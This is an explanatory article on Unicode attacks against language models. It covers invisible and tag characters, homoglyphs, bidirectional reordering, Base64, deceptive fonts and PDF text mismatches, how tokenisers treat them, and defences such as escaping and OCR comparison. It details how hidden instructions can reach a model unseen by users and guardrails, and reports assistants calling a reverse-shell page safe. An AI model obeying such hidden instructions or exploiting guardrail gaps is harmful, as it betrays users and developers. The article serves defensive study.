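# Why Unicode attacks on large language models are hard to filter out

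## How text reaches a language model and what Unicode attacks change

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character computers use for the world's languages and for emoji. Some of these characters look identical to others, some are invisible, and some change the order in which text is displayed. Unicode attacks on large language models (the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) use such characters to write text that a person, a safety filter and the model can each interpret differently.

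The obvious defence against Unicode attacks is to remove or replace unusual characters before any other processing. This works less well than one would expect, partly because of how computers store text.

### From code point to token

Each letter in the word "tea" has a number called a code point. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Introduction* to the standard, code points range from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation in which A to F stand for ten to fifteen. That range holds 1,114,112 code points. Programmers write them with the prefix U+, so "tea" is U+0074, U+0065, U+0061.

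Most of the code space is still empty. The Unicode Consortium published the current version of the standard, 18.0, on 16 September 2026. Its *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) reports 13,007 new characters and a total of 172,808, about 15.5% of the code space. Most of the new characters are ideographs of the ancient Chinese Seal script, which number 11,328. They will interest mainly historians, but a filter that keeps a table of known characters still has to account for them.

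Files and networks carry bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so software needs a rule for turning code points into bytes. The usual rule, UTF-8, uses one byte for each ASCII character (the unaccented English letters, digits, punctuation and control codes of an older American standard) and two to four bytes for every other character. For example, "tea" becomes the bytes 74 65 61 in hexadecimal, and the Cyrillic letter а, U+0430, becomes the two bytes D0 B0.

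To display text, a program decodes the bytes into code points, applies any control characters and then draws glyphs, the shapes that a font supplies for characters or sequences of characters. The Unicode standard leaves these shapes to the font, so a font can draw Latin a and Cyrillic а identically, and most do.

A program called a tokeniser prepares text for a language model. It cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the number of each piece to the model. A common word like "tea" is often a single token, though the split varies between tokenisers. If the last letter is Cyrillic, the bytes no longer match the vocabulary's entry for "tea", so the tokeniser has to build the word from smaller pieces, in many current systems from single bytes. Fonts don't affect this process. The text on the screen and the model's input both come from the same bytes, but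 no step in producing either one checks that they represent the same word.

### Two aims and some terms

An attacker may use Unicode to hide a message from people. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a sentence written in invisible characters. The person cannot see the sentence, but the model receives it with the rest of the page. This is one way to carry out prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's.

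The other aim is to disguise a visible message from a filter. Many applications use a guardrail, a separate filter or classifier that checks the model's input or output. A user who wants an answer that the model's developer has ruled out may spell the request with lookalike letters, hoping that the guardrail will miss it and the model can still process it correctly. Security researchers call an attempt to get a model past its safety rules a jailbreak. The disguise can be visible to the user because the user is the attacker.

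The two aims require different defences. Displaying a hidden message on screen exposes it, but showing a disguised message's characters to a person does not remove the difference in ability between two pieces of software that the disguise depends on. Input sanitisation, which means changing, removing or rejecting characters in an input before a model or filter processes it, is supposed to deal with both.

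### Four families

The methods fall into four families. Here is what each does to "tea", with the plain word for comparison.

| Method | Code points in storage | UTF-8 bytes | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | U+0074 U+0065 U+0061 | 74 65 61 | tea |
| Invisible character | U+0074 U+200B U+0065 U+0061 | 74 E2 80 8B 65 61 | tea |
| Homoglyph | U+0074 U+0065 U+0430 | 74 65 D0 B0 | tea |
| Reordering | U+202E U+0061 U+0065 U+0074 U+202C | E2 80 AE 61 65 74 E2 80 AC | tea |
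| Re-encoding (Base64) | U+0064 U+0047 U+0056 U+0068 | 64 47 56 68 | dGVh |

The invisible character in the table is the zero-width space, which marks a place where a line may break. The number of invisible characters depends partly on the program displaying the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a table in plain text). It kept 130 as invisible, but cautions that some of these may be visible in other programs. That count leaves out the 256 variation selectors, which Unicode puts in another category and which select a particular form of the preceding character, such as the colour version of an emoji. Most of the invisible tag characters, in the block U+E0000 to U+E007F, correspond one for one to ASCII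 characters, so an entire English sentence can be written invisibly.

Homoglyphs are characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points. Unicode gives Latin a and Cyrillic а separate code points because they belong to different alphabets, and programs that sort or search Russian text rely on the distinction.

Reordering exploits the way Unicode handles text that mixes English with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm sets the display order for such text, but a writer can override it with invisible characters called bidirectional controls. In the table, U+202E forces the stored letters a, e, t to appear from right to left, and U+202C ends its effect, so a person reads "tea" where the software has "aet".

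Re-encoding replaces the whole message with a code for it. Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary bytes with a small set of plain characters, turns "tea" into "dGVh", and shifting each letter thirteen places along the alphabet gives "grn". Anyone looking at the screen can see that something is odd. Large models were trained on text containing many such codes and can often decode them, but a simple filter may not. A sanitiser that works character by character has nothing to remove from "dGVh", because every character is an ordinary ASCII letter. The families of attack can also be combined, as in a sentence written in tag characters, which is both re-encoded and invisible.

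### From forged addresses to hidden instructions

People used lookalike characters for fraud well before language models existed. In July 2000, someone registered PayPal's web address with a capital I in place of the lower-case l and used it to collect passwords. That trick needed only ASCII, but many more lookalikes became available when domain names opened to other alphabets. Browsers responded by showing many suspicious names in Punycode, an ASCII spelling that makes the foreign letter obvious. Punycode is used only for web addresses, so it doesn't expose lookalikes in other text.

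In late 2018 the security firm Avanan found phishing emails that got malicious links past the filters of Microsoft's Office 365 by placing invisible zero-width characters inside the links. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes this case and uses the same characters to attack commercial machine-learning services for text.

The fullest early study, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), came two months later. The team attacked five open-source and three commercial systems, with models from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. The systems translated text, detected toxic comments, judged whether one sentence follows from another, picked out names or classified emotion. The team used invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. In a deletion, which the table above does not include, a backspace removes a stray character next to it from the display.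 Deletions are awkward in practice because copying text from a screen usually doesn't copy the deleted character. The team did not consider re-encoding, because they wanted changes that a reader would not notice.

In the experiment, the attacker could make up to five changes per sentence, such as inserting one invisible character or swapping one letter. The attacker could query the system without limit and see its outputs, but not its internals. A search procedure called differential evolution started with 32 random sets of changes and combined the more damaging ones for up to ten rounds. On the translation model, it took an average of 432 seconds to find one adversarial sentence.

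One change to the text significantly lowered the performance of vulnerable systems, and three broke most of them. In one example, the screen showed a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, with a right-to-left override before them that reversed their display. The French translation named account 4321. Altering a short insult lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. On the sentence-comparison task, five changes produced the attacker's chosen answer in up to 80.0% of attempts. Without any changes, the rate would be about 33%, because the chosen answer was sometimes correct. On Google, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same query with 250 zero-width joiners added returned none until the researchers reported the problem.

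Invisible characters, however, had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the name-finding model or the emotion model. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenisers discarded the characters, or that the characters appeared in the models' training data. The same character can therefore harm one system but not another, depending on how it is processed before it reaches the model. The tests of commercial translation used only 20 sentences per service.

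As a defence, the team rendered each input as an image and converted it back to text with optical character recognition, software that reads text from pictures. On the translation model, this stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most of the homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the quality score of translations of unaltered text by 6.2%, because the recognition software made mistakes. Base64 would pass through such a defence unchanged, because its characters, such as "dGVh", are visible in the image. More generally, the paper advised sanitising input to language software as carefully as other programs sanitise theirs.

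It is unclear how far these figures apply to today's chat assistants. The systems of 2021 were small and specialised, and several turned characters they did not know into a single "unknown" token, which threw away information that a byte-level tokeniser keeps. The attacker's goal was also only to make a system fail, whereas someone trying to get a request past a guardrail needs the guardrail to fail and the model behind it to succeed on the same text. Testers still use the four classes of attack from *Bad Characters*. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applied them to GPT models reading program code, and the testing tool garak includes them as a probe for language models.

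Later in 2021, two of the same researchers, Boucher and Anderson, showed in *Trojan Source* how to write program code that means one thing to a human reviewer and another to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Compilers generally reject stray control characters in the code itself but allow them in comments and quoted text. Bidirectional controls placed there can rearrange the displayed line so that working code looks like part of a comment, or a comment looks like working code. In one Python example, the displayed code appears to withdraw money from a bank account and leave a balance of 50. The word "return" looks like part of a comment but is a live instruction, so the function stops early and the balance stays at 100. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages and noted that the controls usually survive copying and pasting.

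Here the compiler processed the code correctly, but the person was deceived. The remedies on Trojan Source's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, therefore include having code editors mark such characters with symbols or warnings. The same problem has since arisen with AI agents that write and run code. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists as one of its threats that a person may approve an agent's request to run a command with administrator rights when the command displayed is not the one that will run.

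Starting in 2024, researchers showed that instructions to chat assistants could be hidden in tag characters, which a person could not see but the model could read and follow. In *Bad Characters*, by contrast, invisible text caused software errors. Variation selectors also became a concern. In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed new rules for them in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, and Unicode 18.0 clarified which uses conform to the standard. It also advises software to make non-conforming uses visible, and the consortium's announcement cites attacks on AI applications as a reason.

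Making hidden characters visible helps human readers but does not change the code points a model receives. To detect these characters in software, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw input with a cleaned, standardised copy and raising an alert whenever cleaning has removed control or format characters. This comparison cannot distinguish an attack from a Persian word whose correct spelling may require a zero-width non-joiner. It also does not help with Base64, where the guardrail and the model receive identical text but differ in their ability to decode it.

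A sanitiser would have to meet three needs. Users want the model to receive the text they see on the screen. A guardrail has to check the message the model will act on, however it is spelled. People who write in Persian, Hebrew or emoji need their text to arrive intact.

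## What people see and what software reads

A person who checks a document before giving it to an assistant sees glyphs, while the assistant receives code points. Display software converts code points into glyphs in several steps, each of which can hide something about the stored text.

### From stored text to the screen

The program first looks up each character's properties in a database that Unicode publishes, including its writing system, its direction and whether a program may ignore it when drawing. If a program has no special support for an ignorable character, it should draw nothing, not even a gap. Without this rule, every new formatting character would show up in older software as an empty box. The rule covers the whole range from U+E0000 to U+E0FFF, which includes the tag characters, 240 of the 256 variation selectors and thousands of code points not yet assigned. So software that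 shows nothing for a sentence written in tag characters is following the standard.

Next, the program looks up the visible characters in a font. The font's cmap table links each code point to the number of a glyph, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) explains, and the glyph supplies the outline to draw. Outlines vary between fonts, so how well a lookalike works depends on the font. Capital I and lower-case l, the pair in the forged PayPal address, are almost the same in Arial but easy to tell apart in most fonts made for programmers. If a font lacks a character, the program borrows a glyph from another font, and a slight difference in weight or width may reveal the substitution. A reviewer can't rely on seeing such differences, because the same text may look odd on one device and normal on another.

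The program then chooses and positions glyphs according to the neighbouring characters, a process typographers call shaping. Arabic letters, for instance, have up to four forms depending on where they stand in a word. The é in "café" may be one code point, U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301, and shaping normally makes the two look alike. An emoji of two parents and a child can consist of three person emoji and two zero-width joiners, so five code points appear on screen as one picture.

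Finally, the program arranges the pieces of each line in display order. The override characters described earlier can reverse text here, but order can also change without them. If an English sentence contains a Hebrew word followed by the number 12, the number appears to the left of the word even though it is stored after it. Readers of Hebrew expect this. A check that treated every difference between stored and displayed order as an attack would flag their ordinary letters and invoices.

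Careful readers sometimes catch hidden text when it takes up room. In July 2026, a man suing a medical practice in Connecticut filed a motion with an instruction to AI systems scattered through it in tiny white type. According to Search Engine Journal, the court noticed because the filing had more white space than his earlier ones. White type is formatting and doesn't involve Unicode. A sentence written in Unicode tag characters would normally have left no extra white space.

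### Why copying does not clean the text

When someone selects text, the program records a start and an end position in the stored text. Copying puts everything between those positions on the clipboard. Someone who copies the version of "tea" with a zero-width space therefore copies four code points, and pasting inserts all four. Some programs clean pasted text, but most have good reason not to, because removing every invisible character would break the family emoji and misspell many Persian words. A screenshot or printout preserves only the glyphs, so it removes invisible characters.

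A user who copies an email into a chat window can therefore pass on a hidden message without having seen it. Invisible characters have turned up in conventional phishing emails. Microsoft (2026) reports that matches for a detection rule aimed at tag characters and similar code points rose sharply from 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Microsoft's filters flagged most of the messages through several layers of protection rather than relying on a single Unicode rule. The counts are rule matches, so they don't measure how many people the messages deceived.

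### When the font carries the disguise

Invisible characters and homoglyphs leave unusual code points in the text, which software can find, but a custom font can disguise text without them. Web pages, PDFs and Word documents can come with their own fonts so that they look the same on every machine, and such a font can draw a different letter for the code point of "a". The idea predates chat assistants. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) used it to mask the content of PDFs from online services, which avoided optical character recognition (OCR) because it required extra computing.

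*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used fonts to hide instructions to language models from human readers. The files stored the instructions in ordinary letters, but the font drew something else in their place. The team asked models to read the files and counted an attempt as successful if the hidden content, either a company slogan or a political viewpoint, reached the user in the answer. With GPT-4o, slogans succeeded in 47% of attempts on web pages and 70% in PDFs, while political content succeeded in 20% on web pages and 63% in PDFs. The team thought that the more complex code of web pages had interfered with the instructions.

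GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at 77% for slogans and 80% for politics. Xiong and colleagues suggest that greater language ability may increase the risk, but six models from two companies are weak evidence for that, and both companies have since released several newer generations. The team also scanned the fonts with 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them.

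Ten volunteers also looked for the instructions by eye. Each received 20 files with visible instructions and 20 with instructions hidden by a font. Together they flagged 144 of the 200 visible instructions and none of the 200 hidden ones. GPT-4o blocked 42 of the hidden ones. The volunteers' results are good evidence that people cannot spot instructions hidden by such a font, but they do not show that fonts hide instructions any better than white text does, because the comparison was with visible text.

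In December 2025 the browser-security company LayerX tested the opposite arrangement, in which the person sees dangerous text and the assistant receives harmless text. Its post, by Roy Paz, describes a web page themed on the video game *BioShock*. The page displayed instructions in large green letters for finding an "easter egg", a hidden extra. Visitors who followed them on their own computers would have opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the machine.

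The page's code contained mostly fan fiction about the game, which the styling hid from visitors. It also contained a block of apparently random letters and digits, which the custom font displayed as the green message. An assistant that fetched the code therefore received a harmless story and some meaningless-looking text.

LayerX asked eleven assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma) whether the page was safe. All of them missed the danger and in many cases encouraged the user to go ahead. Questions designed to draw attention to the trick made no difference. The test used a single page and only assistants that read a page's code without drawing it, so it doesn't show how AI agents that operate a full browser would respond.

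LayerX reported the problem to seven vendors between 14 and 16 December and published their responses.

| Vendor | What happened | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report on 17 December 2025 | Asked for the full 90 days before publication |
| Google | Accepted it on 17 December, closed it on 27 January 2026 | Too dependent on social engineering (deceiving a person into acting) |
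| Anthropic | Closed it on 16 December | Social engineering and the content of prompts and responses are out of scope |
| OpenAI | Closed it on 17 December | Lacks the required impact; such issues are out of scope |
| xAI | Closed it on 17 December | Model issues are out of scope |
| Dia | Closed it on 16 December | In scope only if the attack itself leaks data or takes unauthorised actions |
| Perplexity | Closed it on 17 December | A known limitation of language models; the user has to run the commands |

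LayerX reports that only Microsoft fully addressed the issue. The other vendors have a point, since the page does nothing to a visitor who ignores it. But the user in this scenario sensibly asked the assistant for a second opinion, and its answer made matters worse. LayerX recommends, among other things, that an assistant not call a page safe if it cannot draw the page or analyse its fonts. This change would take little effort.

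More recent systems cope with part of the problem. *Noroboto*, a 2026 post by the legal software maker Tritium, describes several ways of disguising contracts. When the stored text of a whole document was gibberish, ChatGPT 5.5 solved a simple version as a substitution cipher. For harder versions, the strongest models rendered the document as an image and read it with OCR. Tritium then made a contract that displayed "Maryland" as the governing law but stored "Delaware". Every platform tested answered Delaware when given the Word file, and most also relied on the stored text in the PDF. This stored text looked normal, so unlike the gibberish, it gave no sign that something was wrong.

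No character filter can catch this disguise, because "Delaware" consists of ordinary English letters that the filter would have to allow in a legitimate contract. A guardrail that checks meaning has a better chance against the files of Xiong and colleagues, where the hidden instruction is stored in plain English. It has no such chance with the contract or the *BioShock* page, because the stored text is harmless or unreadable and the visible text never reaches the guardrail.

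PDFs allow further mismatches even without a custom font. A PDF can store the instructions for drawing a page separately from the text used for search and screen readers, and the standard does not require the two to match. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make them differ and tested these on seven commercial AI services. Each service used the wrong version of the text for at least 12 of the 25, and the worst did for 21. In 1,260 control runs without the mismatch, no model gave the attacker's answer.

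Some of the files contain nothing hidden. One stores a two-column table column by column, so software that follows the stored order loses track of which entries belong together. Three Anthropic models of different strength failed on exactly the same 15 methods, which suggests that the software extracting the text matters more here than the model.

### Making hidden characters visible

The simplest remedy is escaping, which means showing a code in place of each invisible character. The version of "tea" with a zero-width space then appears as "t\u200Bea". Escaping takes almost no computing and exposes zero-width characters, tag characters and bidirectional controls.

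Showing invisible characters as codes is harder on people whose languages need these characters. The Persian for "I want" normally has a zero-width non-joiner after its second letter, so a page of Persian would be full of codes, and readers would soon learn to ignore them. Software can show fewer codes by marking only characters that have no function in their position, such as a joiner between two English letters, but someone has to write and maintain the rules for each script.

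Escaping invisible characters doesn't expose homoglyphs, which are already visible. A program could escape every character outside ASCII, which would reveal the Cyrillic а in a false "tea" but also turn чай, the Russian word for tea, into "\u0447\u0430\u0439". That is acceptable in a log for security analysts, but it would make Russian unreadable in a chat window.

Some programming tools warn readers about suspicious characters. Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, highlights invisible characters and letters that people may confuse with ASCII ones. It makes exceptions for characters common in the user's own language, which spares a Russian programmer many needless warnings but also leaves more lookalikes unmarked. GitHub, the largest host of shared program code, puts a warning above files that contain bidirectional controls. Such warnings are little trouble for the reader and suit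 program code, where invisible characters are rare. They protect only someone who views the file through that tool, not an AI agent that opens it directly.

Plain-text editors also reveal text disguised by a custom font, because they display it in their own font. In Tritium's demonstration, pasting the disguised text elsewhere revealed the gibberish underneath. A suspicious lawyer could check a clause this way in seconds, but hardly anyone would do it for every clause of a long contract.

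### Comparing the picture with the stored text

Software can make the comparison instead. It draws the page with the page's own fonts, reads the picture with OCR and looks for differences from the stored text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector that inspects only the stored text may miss an attack in the picture, and one that relies only on OCR may miss hidden text.

Murray (2025) built *PhantomLint*, a tool of this kind for finding hidden instructions. It first searches the stored text for passages that resemble any of ten suspicious phrases, such as "give a positive review". For each match, it draws an image of the smallest area of the page that contains the passage and runs OCR on it. It counts suspicious words as hidden if they are in the file but OCR does not find them in the image.

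The tool found the hidden instructions in all 26 test files that Murray made and in all 113 real documents he had collected because they contained such text. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference, a rate of about 0.09%. Two occurred because OCR misread non-English letters, and the third because it misread very small print. Each paper took an average of 68 seconds on a laptop from 2021, or about 62 hours for the whole collection. That speed would be acceptable for an editor checking submissions overnight but too slow for a person waiting for a chat assistant.

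The tool's rate of false alarms is low largely because it runs OCR only on passages that resemble one of the ten phrases on its list. It would therefore skip both the word "Delaware" and LayerX's fan fiction, which resemble none of them. Murray did test a malicious font, but it drew every letter as a blank, which is easier to notice than one word in place of another. A tool that compared every word would catch the false "Delaware", but it would also produce many more OCR errors to sort through. Judging by two of Murray's three false alarms, those errors would probably be most common in languages other than English.

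Using a vision model (a language model that accepts images) instead of OCR introduces a different kind of error. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* warns that such models may silently correct what they transcribe. The correction might remove the difference that the comparison is meant to find.

A service could also ignore the stored text and read only the picture of the page. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested PDFs with remapped glyphs on six platforms. Most systems that extracted the stored text were vulnerable, while those that used OCR were not. Liu and Ming consider rendering the page as an image the strongest defence, provided the service always does it. Google's Gemini web chat resisted all 25 of their methods in PDFs of one, 40 and 80 pages. In a 120-page PDF with the attack at the end, it apparently switched to the stored text, and 21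 of the 25 methods worked.

Reading text as images can also make a model's answers worse. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same tasks as text and as images, and mathematics scores fell by more than 60 points when the images were artificial renderings. On images of real documents, the models often matched or beat their text scores. Font and resolution had a large effect, so a service would have to test its own rendering before relying on it.

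Checking the font once takes less work than checking every page. Tritium's prototype draws the English letters and digits from an embedded font, runs OCR on the picture and compares the result with what the characters should be. The score is 1 − d/n, where n is the number of characters in the test string and d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the OCR result into the test string. The test string has 80 characters and includes capital M and capital D once each. If a font swaps the two and the OCR makes no mistakes, d is 2 and the score is 0.975. Tritium treats any score below 1 as a possible deception.

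That threshold will also flag legitimate decorative fonts that are hard for OCR to read. The prototype covers only English letters and digits, so it would miss tampering with Cyrillic or punctuation, and Tritium says that detection is not guaranteed. Extending it to a Chinese font would mean checking many thousands of glyphs. Websites also use fonts to draw icons such as shopping baskets, often assigning them to code points that Unicode reserves for private use, so a check for unusual mappings would need to allow for these.

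None of these comparisons works as well for a chat message, because plain text has no font of its own. A server that draws the message has to pick one, and the reader's phone may use another. OCR may turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin one, which the comparison would reveal as a mismatch, but it may do the same to an ordinary Russian word. The check can also miss a resemblance that would fool someone reading on a phone if the server's font draws the two characters differently.

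## How tokenisers and models handle unusual characters

A language model receives only token numbers, however the text looks on screen. An unusual character's effect depends on how the tokeniser splits the text around it and on what the model learned about the resulting tokens during training. Both differ between systems, so one model may decode a hidden sentence that another treats as noise.

### How byte-pair encoding works

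Most current models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding. Before training the model, developers create the vocabulary by running a program over a large collection of text. The program starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring pieces (*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, 2026).

Suppose the collection consists of "tea" ten times, "team" five times and "ten" three times. The pair t and e occurs 18 times, more often than any other, so the program adds "te" to the vocabulary and joins the two letters everywhere. The most common pair is now "te" followed by a, which occurs 15 times and gives "tea". The next join, of "tea" and m, gives "team". A real program continues until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose, often more than 100,000 entries.

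To tokenise new text, the program applies the same joins in the same order. The word "tea" needs two joins and becomes one token. The model receives that token rather than the separate letters t, e and a. It then looks up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training that represents the token in all later calculations.

Most tokenisers also split the text into rough chunks beforehand, usually at spaces and punctuation, and can't make joins across chunks. In such a tokeniser, "New York" can never be a single token, however common it is, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues point out in *TokSuite* (2025).

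### How one character changes a whole word

A zero-width space after the t puts three bytes between the t and the e. The first join then fails, and so does the second, which needs the result of the first. The small vocabulary above has no entry for "ea" either, because the program had already merged every e into "te". The word therefore becomes six tokens.

| Text on screen | What is stored | Tokens in the small vocabulary |
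|---|---|---|
| tea | Plain letters | tea |
| tea | Zero-width space after the t | t, E2, 80, 8B, e, a |
| tea | Cyrillic а at the end | te, D0, B0 |

A real vocabulary would probably have one token for "ea" and perhaps another for the zero-width space, making three tokens instead of six. But the token for "tea" would still be missing, so the model wouldn't use its normal embedding for the word.

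Ordinary typing errors have the same effect. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") with its space in the wrong place. The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The last two are the Turkish words for "moon" and "heat", and a model has to infer from context that neither is relevant.

### Characters outside the vocabulary

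Tag characters are rare enough that few vocabularies are likely to have a whole token for each. The tag character U+E0052 is the invisible counterpart of the capital R, U+0052. UTF-8 stores a code point of this size by writing it as 21 binary digits in groups of three, six, six and six:

011 100000 000001 010010

UTF-8 then puts 11110 in front of the first group of bits and 10 in front of each of the others, which gives the four bytes F3 A0 81 92. The ordinary R is the single byte 52, so the two characters share no bytes. A tokeniser with no vocabulary entry covering more than one of the four bytes turns the invisible R into four tokens.

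Current tokenisers produce these byte tokens in two ways, which *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) calls byte-level and byte-fallback. A byte-level tokeniser works as described above and can join any bytes, including parts of characters. The tag versions of all English letters begin with F3 A0 81, so a byte-level tokeniser trained on text with many tag characters might learn those three bytes as one token. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen models and Llama 3 use byte-level tokenisers.

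A byte-fallback tokeniser joins whole characters into tokens and has 256 byte tokens for characters that its vocabulary lacks. According to *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), these byte tokens are never joined, so each missing character takes as many tokens as it has bytes. Llama 1 and 2, the early Mistral models and Google's Gemma 1 to 3 work this way. Firestone and colleagues illustrate this with the "multiocular o", a letter that survives in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. Gemma 3 uses three tokens for the letter and five for the rest of the word it appears in, which means "many-eyed".

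Both designs preserve the input exactly, so anyone can rebuild the original bytes from the tokens. Other tokenisers lose information. Firestone and colleagues list three things a tokeniser can do with text it cannot represent: refuse the whole input, drop the unrepresentable part, or replace that part with something else. Some tokenisers also rewrite the text before splitting it. Practice varies a lot among the 14 tokenisers for which Altıntaş and colleagues collected technical details, eight of which are listed below.

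| Tokeniser | Characters outside the vocabulary | Normalisation | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Byte tokens | None | Kept |
| Llama 3.2 | Byte tokens | None | Kept |
| Gemma 2 | Byte tokens | None | Kept |
| Qwen 3 | Byte tokens | NFC | Kept |
| ByT5 | All text is byte tokens | None | Kept, as three bytes |
| TokenMonster | Ignored | NFD | Kept |
| XGLM | Byte tokens | NFKC | Replaced or removed |
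| mBERT | "Unknown" token | None | Replaced or removed |

Normalisation rewrites equivalent code point sequences into one standard form. NFC combines a letter and its accent into one code point where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC combines them as NFC does, and also replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones.

These differences partly reflect the default settings of software libraries. SentencePiece, a widely used library for building tokenisers, applies a version of NFKC by default, but developers can choose another setting or turn normalisation off. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes similar options, including one that deletes control characters. A developer might choose a setting to improve translation without considering its effect on security.

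Byte tokens also make it harder to notice text that a model can't process properly. Engineers traditionally check a tokeniser by counting how often it outputs "unknown". *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) shows why this fails for TinyLlama, a small open model with byte fallback. On text in Odia, an Indian language, the count was zero because every byte has a token, but 93.6% of the tokens were fragments with no meaning of their own. The older mBERT can't process Odia properly either, but its "unknown" tokens show up in the count. A defender who watches for unknown tokens would likewise miss a message in tag characters.

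Dropping characters can also be dangerous. Firestone and colleagues cite the Unicode standard's warning against silently ignoring malformed bytes, because the text on either side then joins and may take on a new meaning. For example, if a filter checks "te" and "a" separated by a bad byte, and a later program deletes the byte, that program passes on "tea", which the filter never checked.

### What a model learns about the pieces

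Even when a tokeniser preserves a character's bytes, the model can interpret them only if they appeared often enough in its training data. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, estimated how much training the 256 byte tokens had received in several open models. They tokenised 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages and counted the byte tokens that came from characters split into bytes.

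The results varied greatly with the vocabulary. In Hebrew web text, such bytes made up 0.22% of the tokens for Qwen3.8, 12.3% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 43.9% for MiniCPM5-2B, whose tokeniser therefore handles much of ordinary Hebrew as unusual characters. In Amharic, an Ethiopian language, they made up 45% even for Qwen3.8. A security rule that treated runs of byte tokens as suspicious would have to differ for each model and would often flag ordinary Amharic text in all three.

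Nobody outside the companies can count the real training data, so the team also examined the embeddings. Training usually changes an embedding's length. In Qwen3.8-27B, untrained entries had a length of about 0.23, while ordinary tokens had a median of 0.93. The 13 byte values that can't occur in valid UTF-8 were still close to 0.23. The byte F3, which begins every tag character, never occurred in the 540 megabytes, but its embedding's length was in the trained range, between 0.70 and 0.95.

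The length for F3 does not show that the model had read much tag text, because the bytes F1 and F2 had lengths in the same range and Unicode has not assigned any character that begins with either. Something else, such as corrupted files in the training data, must have trained F1 and F2, and it could have trained F3 as well. Zhang and colleagues connect all three bytes with rare Chinese characters, but the UTF-8 encodings of those characters start with lower bytes.

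There is firmer evidence that invisible characters get into training data and that models can learn from them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* uses them as a watermark to let writers check whether a model was trained on their work. The marks survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training text, and ten tokenisers, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, recognised the characters. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on collections that included marked documents. When prompted with the first part of a mark, the models often wrote the rest. With just 40 marked documents, 4% of the collection, this happened for more than 28% of documents. So a model can learn invisible patterns from fairly little text, although completing a memorised sequence is easier than decoding a new message.

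Altıntaş and colleagues measured the effect of the tokeniser alone. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that were alike except for their tokenisers. Each model answered simple multiple-choice questions in normal form and again with altered text, and the team calculated the relative drop in accuracy:

(normal accuracy − accuracy on altered text) ÷ normal accuracy

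Decorative Unicode lettering, such as letters in circles, caused the largest average relative drop of any alteration, 0.53, which would take a model that normally got 80% right down to about 38%. The model with XGLM's tokeniser lost only 0.11, because NFKC normalisation had turned most of the decorative letters back into plain ones before the model received them. This also means that the model cannot write decorative letters or tell them from plain ones.

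Increasing model size helped little. Three models that differed only in size (300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters) had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 across all alterations, and much larger commercial-scale models did only modestly better. But these were not chat assistants, and they answered multiple-choice questions without being able to work through a strange spelling before answering. An assistant that can first write the text out in plain letters may well do better.

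### Why a guardrail and a model can disagree

An application with a guardrail usually has two tokenisers and two models. Suppose a message contains an instruction in tag characters to answer in French. If the guardrail's tokeniser drops characters outside its vocabulary, the guardrail checks the message without the instruction. If it replaces them with "unknown" tokens, the guardrail can detect the characters but not identify them. The assistant's tokeniser may pass every byte to its model, and the assistant then answers in French.

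A guardrail and the model it protects can process the same text differently even with the same tokeniser, because they have different training. Guardrails have to check each message quickly, so developers keep them small. A typical one is a classifier with at most a few hundred million parameters, trained on examples of harmful and harmless prompts. If nearly all those examples used normal spelling, the classifier has had little chance to learn that "tea" with a Cyrillic а still means "tea". The protected model may have learned this from trillions of tokens of web text, including misspellings and odd characters.

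A shared tokeniser would not help with Base64 either, because the guardrail may lack the larger model's ability to decode it or to write a short program that does.

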